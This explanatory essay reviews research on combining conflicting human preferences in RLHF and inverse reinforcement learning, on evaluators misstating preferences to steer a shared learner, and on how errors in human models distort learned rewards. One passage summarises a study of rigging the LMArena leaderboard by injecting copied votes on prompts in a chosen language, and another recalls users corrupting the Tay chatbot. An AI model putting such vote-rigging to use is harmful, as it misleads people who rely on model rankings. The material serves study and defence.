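Maximising average value assumes that strength of preference can be compared across people. Suppose the second group prefers not rinsing by only 2 but answers twice as reliably as the first, with β = 2 instead of 1. Its choices would be the same as before, but the average value of rinsing would be 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, so the robot should always rinse. Recording who gave each answer would not reveal which of the two cases is true. The methods of Shirali and colleagues and of Gölz and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that everyone has the same β.

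Echenique and colleagues address it more directly, pointing to work by the economists d'Aspremont and Gevers on Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem treats preferences as rankings whose strength cannot be compared between people. If some comparison is possible, averaging becomes an option. Response times are meant to supply that comparison. But the method assumes that everyone has the same decision threshold, meaning that everyone is equally careful. In the drift-diffusion model, a careful customer with a mild preference makes the same choices as a less careful one with a preference twice as strong, but takes four times as long. With many answers per person, a learner could estimate individual thresholds, but it would still have to assume something about how noisy each person's thinking is.

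Minimising the worst regret needs the same comparison. If the second group in the story is careful rather than passionate, the robot should rinse half the time instead of a third. This aim also ignores the size of groups, so a group with 1% of customers can influence the policy as much as one with 60%. A related aim is to maximise the value that the worst-off group receives. But adding 10 to all of one group's values changes none of its choices and can still change which group counts as worst off, so Shirali and colleagues rule out this aim for preferences learned from comparisons. Regret avoids this problem because the added constant cancels.

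Proportionality does not require comparing strengths of preference, and it gives 60% in both versions of the story. It assumes that a group's size determines what it is owed, and it ignores second choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second gets nothing if the shares are known exactly. It also assumes that a random choice is acceptable, which may be reasonable for film recommendations but not for a factual question that 40% of evaluators get wrong.

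Personalisation has the best figures in the table because each customer has their own robot. It assumes that one person's answer does not affect anyone else and that the system should give people what they prefer. The first assumption would fail if all the robots drew on one building's limited water supply, and the company would again have to weigh some customers' preferences against others'. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They favour average reward as the natural default aim, but regard the choice as a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

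## What if people misstate their preferences to steer the result?

The methods for handling disagreement assume that people answer sincerely, even if they make mistakes. But a person who shares a system with others can sometimes get a better result by exaggerating their preferences.

Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, share a robot that vacuums every evening. It asks each for a number of minutes between 0 and 60, then vacuums for the average. Ana wants 20 minutes and Ben wants 40, so if both are honest, the robot vacuums for 30. If Ben asks for 60 instead, the average is 40, which is what he wants. Ana can respond by asking for 0, which brings the average back to 30. Neither can then gain by changing their answer.

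The result happens to match the average of their honest answers, but the robot can learn little from the answers they gave about what each person wants. If Ana wanted 5 minutes and Ben wanted 35, they would also end up asking for 0 and 60, and the robot would vacuum for 30 minutes instead of 20.

### Several principals and one robot

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a game in which one robot acts for several people whose reward functions it does not know. When a robot serves only one person, the two share a goal, so the person gains by teaching it well. With several people, the robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, while each person cares only about their own.

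In the version they study most closely, the people first demonstrate the task and the robot then acts. If person i demonstrates trajectory τ_i and the robot turns all N demonstrations into its own behaviour by a rule g, a selfish person picks the demonstration that maximises the average value of

R_i(g(τ_1, …, τ_N))

A rule is straightforward if everyone has a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others do. Ana and Ben's robot does not have this property, because Ana's best answer depends on Ben's. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved for voting in 1978. Under a technical condition on the demonstrations, every straightforward rule is a lottery over rules of two kinds:

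- The robot only ever chooses between two fixed trajectories.
- One person chooses from a menu of trajectories, or of lotteries over trajectories, and the others have no say.

Drawing one flatmate at random and following that person's wishes is therefore straightforward, but it misses compromises. Suppose three cleaning schedules are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle schedule has the highest total, 0.8, but the robot never picks it because it is nobody's favourite, so the total is always 0.6.

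### How to mislead a feature-matching learner

Gibbard's theorem implies that a profitable lie exists somewhere, but not that anyone could find it. For one common family of IRL methods, finding it is easy. These methods describe a trajectory by a list of features φ(τ), such as the minutes spent vacuuming, and assume Boltzmann rationality with a reward that is a weighted sum of those features:

P(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w)

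where w holds the weight of each feature and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the learner pools N demonstrations, it looks for the w that maximises

w · [φ(τ_1) + … + φ(τ_N)] − N × log Z(w)

The slope of log Z(w) is the average of the features that the model predicts. At the maximum the two terms balance, so

average features under the learned model = [φ(τ_1) + … + φ(τ_N)] / N

The learner is doing what the vacuuming robot did, with features in place of reported minutes. If Ben's ideal policy has features φ*, he can make the average equal φ* by demonstrating

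N × φ* − (sum of the others' features)

which for vacuuming is 2 × 40 − 20 = 60 minutes. If no possible demonstration has those features, he picks the closest one. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find it in polynomial time, by minimising a squared distance subject to linear constraints. Researchers in voting theory have sometimes hoped that profitable lies would take too long to compute, but that hope fails here.

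In the July version, Fickinger and colleagues tested a similar calculation with two simulated people on a 5-by-6 grid. The second person did best by being honest when the first cared only about a feature that the second also valued, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the first cared only about a feature that the second was indifferent to. The calculation assumes that the second person knows both the learning method and the first person's demonstration. It is also approximate when the robot then maximises the learned reward, because the robot's behaviour may differ from the average of the demonstrations.

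### Making a lie costly

Ben's lie is free if he only types in a number. If he has to vacuum his own flat for 60 minutes when he wants 40, he pays for it. Fickinger and colleagues add this cost to the model. Person i now maximises

c × R_i(τ_i) + average of R_i(robot's trajectory)

where c measures how much the direct consequences of the demonstration matter compared with the robot's later behaviour.

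Suppose every return is a whole number between 0 and M. Any demonstration other than a person's best has a return at least 1 lower, so giving it lowers their payoff by at least c. The robot's behaviour is worth at most M to them, so a lie can gain them at most M. If c is greater than M, honesty is the best strategy under any rule the robot might follow, although a person with several equally good demonstrations can still choose among them strategically. If returns are not whole numbers, c must exceed M/d, where d is the smallest gap between a person's best return and any lower one. With M = 10 and d = 0.5, c must exceed 20.

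Fickinger and colleagues define M as the largest reward for a single step, which makes their stated bound on c too low for longer tasks. Over T steps, a person could gain up to T × M by lying, so by the same argument c has to exceed T × M.

These conditions are hard to meet. If people do a job themselves for one month and the robot then does it for ten years, c is roughly 1/120. In a grid-world simulation, the strategic person became honest only once c was above 100. But direct consequences can reduce lying even when they are too small to eliminate it. Fickinger and colleagues show this with an example in which three people vote on three options. The option with the most votes wins, and a lottery settles ties. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1.

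A voter who values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 can gain by lying only if the other two voters split between the second and third options. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.33 on average. Voting for the second option instead makes it win, which is worth 0.4. In general, a voter gains from switching whenever their second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true for one third of all possible sets of values.

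Suppose each voter also receives the value of the option they vote for, as if they had to try it out first, with c = 1. The honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the lie is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so this voter votes honestly. Voting for the second choice is better only if twice its value exceeds the value of the first choice plus 1/3. That holds for one ninth of possible values, mostly those of voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two options.

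Fickinger and colleagues also propose a procedure that learns more than each person's favourite. People take turns to choose an action, and the robot carries it out only if that person has not chosen it before. Someone who prefers good things sooner therefore chooses their favourite action first, then their second favourite, and so on. Actions chosen earlier score more, and the robot finally picks an action with probability proportional to its score. They prove that the worst-case distortion grows no faster than √(M log M), where M is now the number of actions. The drawback is that the procedure has a 50% chance of stopping early and picking an action at random.

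### One dishonest evaluator

Evaluators who compare clips can usually misstate a preference as easily as state it truthfully, because they only have to choose the worse clip. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. Pooled comparisons approximate a Borda count, under which a person who prefers A to B and B to C can help A by claiming to prefer C to B, because this lowers the score of B, A's main rival.

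Learning a separate reward function for each person does not solve the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that learn these functions and then maximise their average. In the paper, a method is strategyproof if nobody can gain, on average, by answering according to a false reward function, whatever the others do.

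One of their counterexamples can be adapted to the flat. Schedule A cleans half the dishes and half the floors, and schedule B cleans three quarters of the dishes and no floors. Ana cares only about dishes and Ben only about floors. If both report honestly, A has a total value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B has 0.75, so the robot picks A. Suppose Ana answers as if she disliked clean floors as much as she likes clean dishes. A's reported total falls to 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, below B's 0.75, so the robot switches to B. Ana's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

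The loss can be much larger. Suppose nine people each value clean floors at 1. A tenth person gets 0.1 from a different schedule, which leaves the floors dirty and plays music that nobody cares about. If the tenth person claims to value the music at 10, that schedule wins, and the true total falls from 9 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data. The false report succeeds because the method accepts a stated preference much stronger than the real preferences of the other nine.

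### The price of a strategyproof method

In general, no method can remove the incentive to misstate preferences (that is, be strategyproof) without risking a large loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable total.

Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each. Everything else is worth almost nothing, so the shared second choice has the highest total value, nearly 10. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the older version of Gibbard's result for rules without lotteries, shows that a strategyproof method either follows one fixed person or never considers more than two outcomes. Following one person gives a total of about 1, and a method limited to two outcomes may have no good option. Lotteries do not help, because the proof allows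 many possible second choices, and a method that draws from fixed pairs rarely selects the shared one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the situations the method has to handle. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others. Rinsing and vacuuming would satisfy the second assumption if the robot had time for any combination of the two, but not if it had to split one hour between them. The ten-person example violates it because choosing one option excludes all the others.

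Their algorithm, the pessimistic median, works in four steps:

1. It estimates each person's feature weights from that person's own comparisons, by maximum likelihood.
2. It draws a region around each estimate that contains the reported weights with high probability.
3. For every combination of weights in these regions, it takes the median across people, one feature at a time. This gives a set of plausible medians.
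4. It scores each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians and picks the policy with the highest score.

Exaggerating a preference can shift the average but not the median. If a third flatmate wants 30 minutes of vacuuming, the median of 20, 30 and 40 is 30, and it stays there if Ben asks for 60 instead of 40. He can move it only by asking for less than 30, which makes the result worse for him. In the algorithm, the reports are weights instead of minutes. When features are independent, the best policy maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each one with a negative median weight. The method therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and with perfect data nobody can gain by lying.

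With limited data, estimation errors can shift the median and leave a small incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the possible gain from lying by a constant times κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the bound. The factor κ measures how well a person's comparisons cover every possible policy. They need to cover all policies, not just the best one, because a lie could steer the robot towards any of them.

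For honest evaluators, the bound on the loss in average reward has two terms. The first is proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of people, so it shrinks as more people take part. The second is proportional to k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each person makes. If the number of people doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

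The first term depends on the median being close to the average when there are many people. That is reasonable if preferences are symmetric, but the proof doesn't account for cases where they aren't. In the earlier dishwasher example, the median value of rinsing is 2 and the average is −0.4, however many customers there are, so the algorithm rinses for everyone. The median gives no extra weight to strong claims, true or false, so it can fail a minority that really does care more.

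### When every answer is already as strong as possible

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem of exaggeration in ordinary pooled RLHF depends on how noisy honest answers are. The result assumes that the trained system chooses between two options with the learned probability, instead of always picking the higher-scoring one, and that everyone judges the same mix of questions.

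A customer with the mild preference for rinsing, who would honestly pick it 88% of the time, can make the robot rinse slightly more often by picking it every time. In this model, exaggerating always benefits the person who does it. But if everyone already picks their favourite every time, nobody can exaggerate further, and pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof. The robot would then act as if it drew a customer at random each evening and followed that person's choice, so the share of evenings on which it rinses would match the share of customers whose first choice is rinsing.

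In the noisy case, a careful person who always picks the option they prefer counts as "lying" only because they make fewer errors than the learner expects. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from the random draw has no limit in the worst case, where a few people with very strong preferences oppose a mild majority. They found only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, but they estimated people's preferences by assuming that those people had answered sincerely.

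Another option is to pay people for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to auction-style payments and to peer-prediction schemes, which can reward truthful answers even when no one can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

### Do people really do this?

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is a clear case of users steering a shared system. It learned from the tweets it received, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues make the plausible but untested suggestion that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

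Controlled experiments show that people change their behaviour when they know a system is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that it mainly used listening time. Those who expected personal recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not. They also made more use of controls that the instructions had never mentioned, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain everything. Nearly half of the participants reported similar tactics on real platforms, such as ignoring songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

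These listeners were mostly trying to help an algorithm serve them. They weren't competing with anyone over the result, and people can click "like" more often without misstating what they like. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the assumption that people behave the same way whatever algorithm is learning from them, but it only weakly supports the claim that people lie to gain an advantage over one another.

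Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) come closer to a shared system in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Their participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. According to their university's account, WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, people who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. The effect continued after they learned that the training had stopped. The remedy of Fickinger and colleagues requires that people lose enough by changing their behaviour that they don't change it, and a few dollars was not enough here. But these people may have sincerely wanted the AI to be fair, in which case a learner would correctly infer what they wanted from the AI but misjudge how they would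 normally play.

People can also steer a result without giving false answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines LMArena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. In the attack it studies, an attacker finds the language in which a chosen model ranks highest and adds up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the dataset, on prompts in that language. The added votes were copies of existing ones, so the study shows that the ranking is vulnerable but not that anyone has attacked it this way. The pessimistic median would not protect against this attack, because it assumes that the designers choose which comparisons each person sees.

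None of these studies measured how often evaluators misstate their preferences when their answers train a shared reward model. Paid annotators may have little reason to, since many will never use the product, and carelessness is probably the more common problem. Users who rate a system they rely on have more to gain. Careless answers drift towards an even split, while strategic answers are often unusually consistent. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes to filter and weight feedback from unvetted users by its quality, but a filter that favours consistency could give the most weight to people who exaggerate. A better test for strategic answers would copy the design of Cen and colleagues and tell a random half of evaluators that their answers will affect the system. People might also answer more carefully if they know their answers count, but that would not easily explain answers that reverse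 a preference.

A learner that assumes people report their true preferences has a wrong human model when they don't, and the error can remain after the conflict that caused it ends. If Ana moves out, a robot that believed Ben's request will vacuum for 60 minutes, although he wants 40. If the robot had known why he asked for 60, it could have concluded only that he wanted at least 30.

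## How far does a small error in the human model distort the learned objective?

To mislead the robot, Ben behaved very differently from what its human model predicted. Sincere people also deviate from any human model, though usually by less. Learning from behaviour can therefore work only if a small error in the model causes only a small error in the learned reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, conclude that a small error in the human model usually produces only a small error in the reward function, so better models of people should steadily produce better reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward function. Their theorems do not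 contradict each other, because the two groups measure error differently and let the learner consider different reward functions, and the answer depends on both choices.

### The size of a modelling error

Hong and colleagues compare what a person does with what the human model predicts for someone with the same reward function. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the person's actions, of

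log(probability that the person takes the action / probability that the model gives it)

It is 0 when the two policies agree. Take the evaluators who answer at random 10% of the time. With a return gap of 1, they pick the better clip 70.8% of the time, while the plain Bradley–Terry model predicts 73.1%. The divergence is

0.708 × log(0.708/0.731) + 0.292 × log(0.292/0.269) = 0.0013

A learner that uses the plain model fits the 70.8% and infers a gap of 0.885, an error of 0.115. In this case, a small modelling error leads to a small reward error.

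### A person built to fool the learner

A small error in the human model can badly distort the learned objective. Hong and colleagues prove this for continuous actions, such as the setting of a dial. For every dataset and every human model, and however small a divergence we allow, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that divergence of the model in every state and for every reward function, but whose reward the learner estimates with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two reward functions under consideration. Every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error does not come from unlucky data.

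In their example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes the person's taste. People with θ near 0 like low settings, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. The learner has a single record, in which someone set the dial to 1, so it infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 are a billion times more drawn to a narrow band of settings right next to 1 than the model predicts. If the band is a trillionth of the dial wide, they choose it less than 0.1% of the time, so their policy is almost the same as the model's. Yet the record fits them far better than it fits anyone who likes high settings.

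Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, and they seem right. The quirk has to lie exactly where the data fell, and a setting of 0.999 must remain as rare as before. A few more records from the same person would also reveal the mistake, because nearly all of them would be low settings.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues' more hopeful theorem needs a condition called strong log-concavity. A graph of the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter must be dome-shaped, with a curvature of at least some positive number c everywhere. As the parameter rises, the action's probability may rise and then fall, but once it starts to fall it cannot rise again. They give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate better should never turn that person towards vanilla.

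Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits, at their true reward function.

With unlimited data, the learner chooses the parameters that minimise a loss, the average of −log P(recorded action). At the true parameters, this loss exceeds the lowest value any model could reach by exactly the divergence, so the loss at the learner's choice is lower by at most that amount. Log-concavity makes the loss rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the learner's choice. The squared distance between the learner's choice and the true parameters is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

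Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this version of the argument assumes it only for the model. This helps designers, because they can check the assumption for their own model but not for a person.

For a choice between two clips, the curvature is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of picking the better one. It is 0.25 for equal clips and 0.045 for a gap of 3. If the gap is known to lie between −3 and 3, the minimum curvature c is 0.045, and the bound on the squared error for the slightly careless evaluators is 2/0.045 × 0.0013, or about 0.06. The error can therefore be at most 0.24, and the actual error was 0.115. But if gaps of up to 10 are possible, some choices are nearly certain, c falls to 0.000045, and the bound allows an error of almost 8, which is too large to be useful.

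Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If a person uses a discount factor of γ₁ and the model assumes γ₂, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500, before multiplying by 2/c. In the paper's gridworlds, the unknown reward lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error cannot exceed 9. The theorem therefore shows that the error goes to zero as the bias does, but it gives no useful limit for a bias of realistic size.

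The condition can also fail in ordinary settings. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. This could happen if going up led to a choice of two prizes, one worth θ and the other worth 10 − θ. A learner that sees the person go up cannot tell whether θ is 2 or 8. Any action that keeps several plans open might behave this way, since its value is that of the best plan, and which plan is best depends on the reward.

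### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether natural biases behave like the optimistic theorem or the pessimistic one. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and headed for the goal too boldly. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed that neither bias existed. As the biases grew stronger, the reward error rose smoothly and less than proportionally with the divergence.

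The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from 10,000 recorded actions. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways or had not finished learning to play.

For the last test, ten people played a version with simpler controls, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of a near-optimal player, and its reward error fell as the researchers mixed more of the imitated human policy into that model.

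The test with people is weaker evidence than it sounds. The mixture ended at the policy the learner was observing, so the error was bound to be small by then. The test is informative only in showing that nothing went badly wrong at the intermediate steps. Researchers trying to improve a model of people do not know that policy in advance and may not approach it in a straight line. In all of these experiments, the learner was also estimating a single unknown number, which leaves out the difficulty on which Skalse and Abate's results depend.

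### When are two reward functions close?

Hong and colleagues measure reward error by the distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be a poor guide to how serious the error is. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the best policy the same. Changing a reward from 0.001 to −0.001 hardly changes the numbers, but the learner is now penalized for what it was previously rewarded for.

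They compare reward functions by how they rank policies instead. Every reward function puts all possible policies in order, from the highest average return to the lowest. Three kinds of change leave this order alone:

- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number
- paying a reward earlier or later, with an adjustment that exactly offsets the discounting (known as potential shaping)
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward

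Their distance, called a STARC metric, is unaffected by all three. It replaces each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, rescales the result to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two results. Two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank policies the same way, 1 apart if they rank them in opposite order, and 0.5 apart if only one of them gives every policy the same value.

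This measure is useful because it tracks the harm a wrong reward function can do. If a system switches to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward, the person's worst-case loss, as a share of the difference between their best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. Any other measure that gives such upper and lower bounds agrees with this one up to constant factors.

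Skalse and Abate call a human model ε-robust to a certain kind of misspecification if a learner with unlimited data is guaranteed to end up within ε of the true reward function. The guarantee must hold for every true reward function and for every reward function that fits the behaviour equally well. They also require that the same guarantee hold when the model is correct, and that people never do anything that is impossible under the model.

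### What the common models tolerate

In this framework, a learner that assumes the wrong β, the reliability of people's choices, gets only the scale of the rewards wrong. It still ranks every policy correctly, so the error is harmless when the system serves one person.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that this is the only misspecification under which a Boltzmann-rational model always ranks every policy correctly. If the learner only needs to find the best policy, the person can make mistakes in any pattern, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen and the best action in each state is the most likely. The learner can therefore still find the best policy from someone who is careless about plates and careful about knives, though it may misjudge which of two inferior policies is worse. A model that assumes people always act optimally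 tolerates no misspecification.

Even a small error in the discount factor or the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of what happens after each action) can badly distort the learned objective. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what they had supposed a year earlier. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same holds for an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics. The proofs cover any model that is insensitive to shaping or to moving reward between outcomes, so they are likely to cover future models too.

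### A stop at the sink

Skalse and Abate explain the discount result with an environment of three places, which we can add example numbers to. An evening starts in the kitchen and ends in bed. A person can go straight to bed, which is worth 1, or stop at the sink on the way. Stopping gives them a reward of a when they reach the sink and b one step later, when they leave it. This person enjoys having a clean sink but not cleaning it, so a = 0 and b = 2. Their discount factor is 0.9, so the stop is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With β = 1, they stop at the sink 69% of the time.

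The learner has the correct value of 1 for going straight to bed, and it correctly infers a value of 1.8 for the stop. But it assumes a discount factor of 0.91, so its solutions are the infinitely many pairs of values a and b that satisfy a + 0.91b = 1.8.

| Inferred a | Inferred b | Value of the stop with a discount factor of 0.91 | Value with the true factor of 0.9 | Better choice with the true factor |
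|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.78 | Stop at the sink |
| 91 | −98.02 | 1.80 | 2.78 | Stop at the sink |
| −91 | 101.98 | 1.80 | 0.78 | Straight to bed |

All of these rows fit the data equally well. If the learner had assumed a factor of 0.9, this would not matter, because every pair that fitted would have valued the stop at 1.8. With the wrong factor, the early and late rewards no longer cancel, leaving the error of 0.01 multiplied by a shift of about 100. An error of 0.001 would do the same damage with a shift of 1,000. If rewards can be arbitrarily large, any error can do this much damage, which is why the theorem holds for every error, however small.

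The example also suggests that a learner could avoid the problem by picking the smallest rewards that fit. It would then choose a = 0.98 and b = 0.90, and under the true discount factor it would value the stop at 1.79. The theorem shows only that the data and the human model do not rule out the last row of the table, not that a sensible algorithm would pick it. Any protection therefore has to come from something else, such as a preference for small rewards.

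A wrong model of the dynamics has much the same effect. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person walks on a slippery grid. If they try to go right, they move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for moving straight right and 0 for each diagonal, and another gives −3 for straight right and 3 for each diagonal. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, so people with either function behave identically on this grid. But if the learner's model leaves out the slipperiness, every move in that model goes straight, and trying to go right earns 3 under the first function and −3 under the second.

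The slippery grid example involves a large mistake about the dynamics, but a tiny mistake can do as much harm if the rewards are larger. For example, if two possible outcomes are worth 100 and −100, their expected value is 0 when they are equally likely, but 2 when the better outcome has a 51% chance.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous human model is robust to small changes in the person's policy. For example, a person who values rinsing the plates at 0.004 rinses 50.1% of the time, and one who values it at −0.004 rinses 49.9% of the time, so their policies are almost the same even though their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate later acknowledge that the basic proof relies on people who barely care either way, who may be rare. Excluding reward functions with small numbers does not exclude these faint preferences, because shaping can turn them into large rewards that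 nearly cancel, as in the table.

### Why both sets of theorems can be true

The most important difference is whether the data single out one reward function. Hong and colleagues assume that they do, and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. In the kitchen, this is like telling the learner that a = 0. It then infers b = 1.98 instead of 2, so the small error in the discount factor causes a small error in the reward. Without that knowledge, a and b can change together without changing the person's behaviour. The log-probability of every action is constant in that direction, so c is 0, the bound of Hong and colleagues is infinite, and their theorem does not apply in Skalse and Abate's setting.

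Hong and colleagues considered a stricter measure of error, which judges a learned reward by how well a policy trained on it performs in a new environment. They rejected it because some environments magnify even a small disagreement between reward functions without limit. Skalse and Abate found a similar problem. A learner with the wrong discount factor is in effect using its reward function in a slightly different environment from the one it assumes it learned in, and even with a correct human model, a reward function learned in one environment is not guaranteed to work in another.

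The choice of distance also depends on how much small differences in reward should matter. Suppose the stop at the sink is worth 1.01 and the learner thinks it is worth 0.99. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error. Skalse and Abate would count it as a complete reversal if these were the only two policies, because they divide the loss by the difference between the best policy and the worst. For one evening, the parameter distance is more sensible, since the person loses only 0.01. The ranking distance is more informative when the scale of the rewards is unknown, as it usually is when β is unknown.

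The encouraging bound of Hong and colleagues is an average over datasets, for one true reward function and the states that the person visits, whereas the guarantee that Skalse and Abate look for must hold for every true reward function, so a single counterexample rules it out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and suggest asking instead whether the learned reward would be close to the true one with high probability. If the true reward function probably belongs to some set of simple functions, and the learner also prefers members of that set, it is enough for the human model to be robust within the set.

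How much it helps to limit the possible rewards depends on the limit. If exactly one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is best, so an error in it does no harm. If rewards may depend on the state and the action but not on the next state, the slippery grid example no longer applies, though reward shaping can still cause errors when the assumed dynamics are wrong. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows how a worst-case analysis can fail without any limit on the rewards. For every policy in its example, some reward function that fits the demonstrations makes the loss arbitrarily large, so the analysis gives no reason to choose one policy over another.

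Results are more encouraging when the scale and shaping of the reward are fixed in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation rule to select one reward function, then bounds the reward error by the errors in estimating the person's policy and the value of their actions. The bound multiplies the policy error by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99, so it is stable but not tight. It covers only estimation errors, and the normalisation rule may still select the wrong reward function.

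### What to do about it

Skalse and Abate point out that several reward functions fit the data equally well in most real problems, so the uniqueness assumption of Hong and colleagues is usually false. They also call the strong log-concavity assumption opaque and object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether to expect it in typical cases. Hong and colleagues do not discuss Skalse and Abate's theorems, but they dismiss their own worst case as an adversarial construction that is unlikely to occur. The same could be said of the example in which a person gets −91 for reaching the sink and 102 for leaving it.

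Skalse and Abate make the stronger case on uniqueness, and Hong and colleagues partly concede it by listing the ambiguity of rewards and the choice of distance as limitations. Hong and colleagues also warn that someone who relies on their bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward function without knowing it. They do have at least some experiments bearing on how likely a practical learner is to go wrong, which Skalse and Abate's theorems do not indicate. The later paper *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups as evidence that reward inference is brittle, although Hong and colleagues mostly argue the opposite.

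The practical advice differs less than the theorems. Hong and colleagues want more research on models of human behaviour, because they expect each improvement to help. Skalse and Abate want people to use IRL cautiously, inspect the reward functions it produces, combine it with other kinds of data, and train policies on the assumption that the reward may be wrong. A designer could reasonably do all of this, but the theorems change the priorities. Estimating β for a single user is mostly wasted effort, while the discount factor matters a great deal, and published estimates of how fast people discount vary widely. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

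Observing people in more than one environment attacks the ambiguity directly. Suppose the same person sometimes has to wait an extra step at the sink before leaving. The stop is then worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, and they make it 65% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 now has two equations:

a + 0.91b = 1.80

a + 0.83b = 1.62

(0.83 is 0.91², rounded.) The solution is a = −0.2 and b = 2.2. The error of 0.01 has grown to 0.2 because the two situations are so similar, but the extreme solutions no longer occur.

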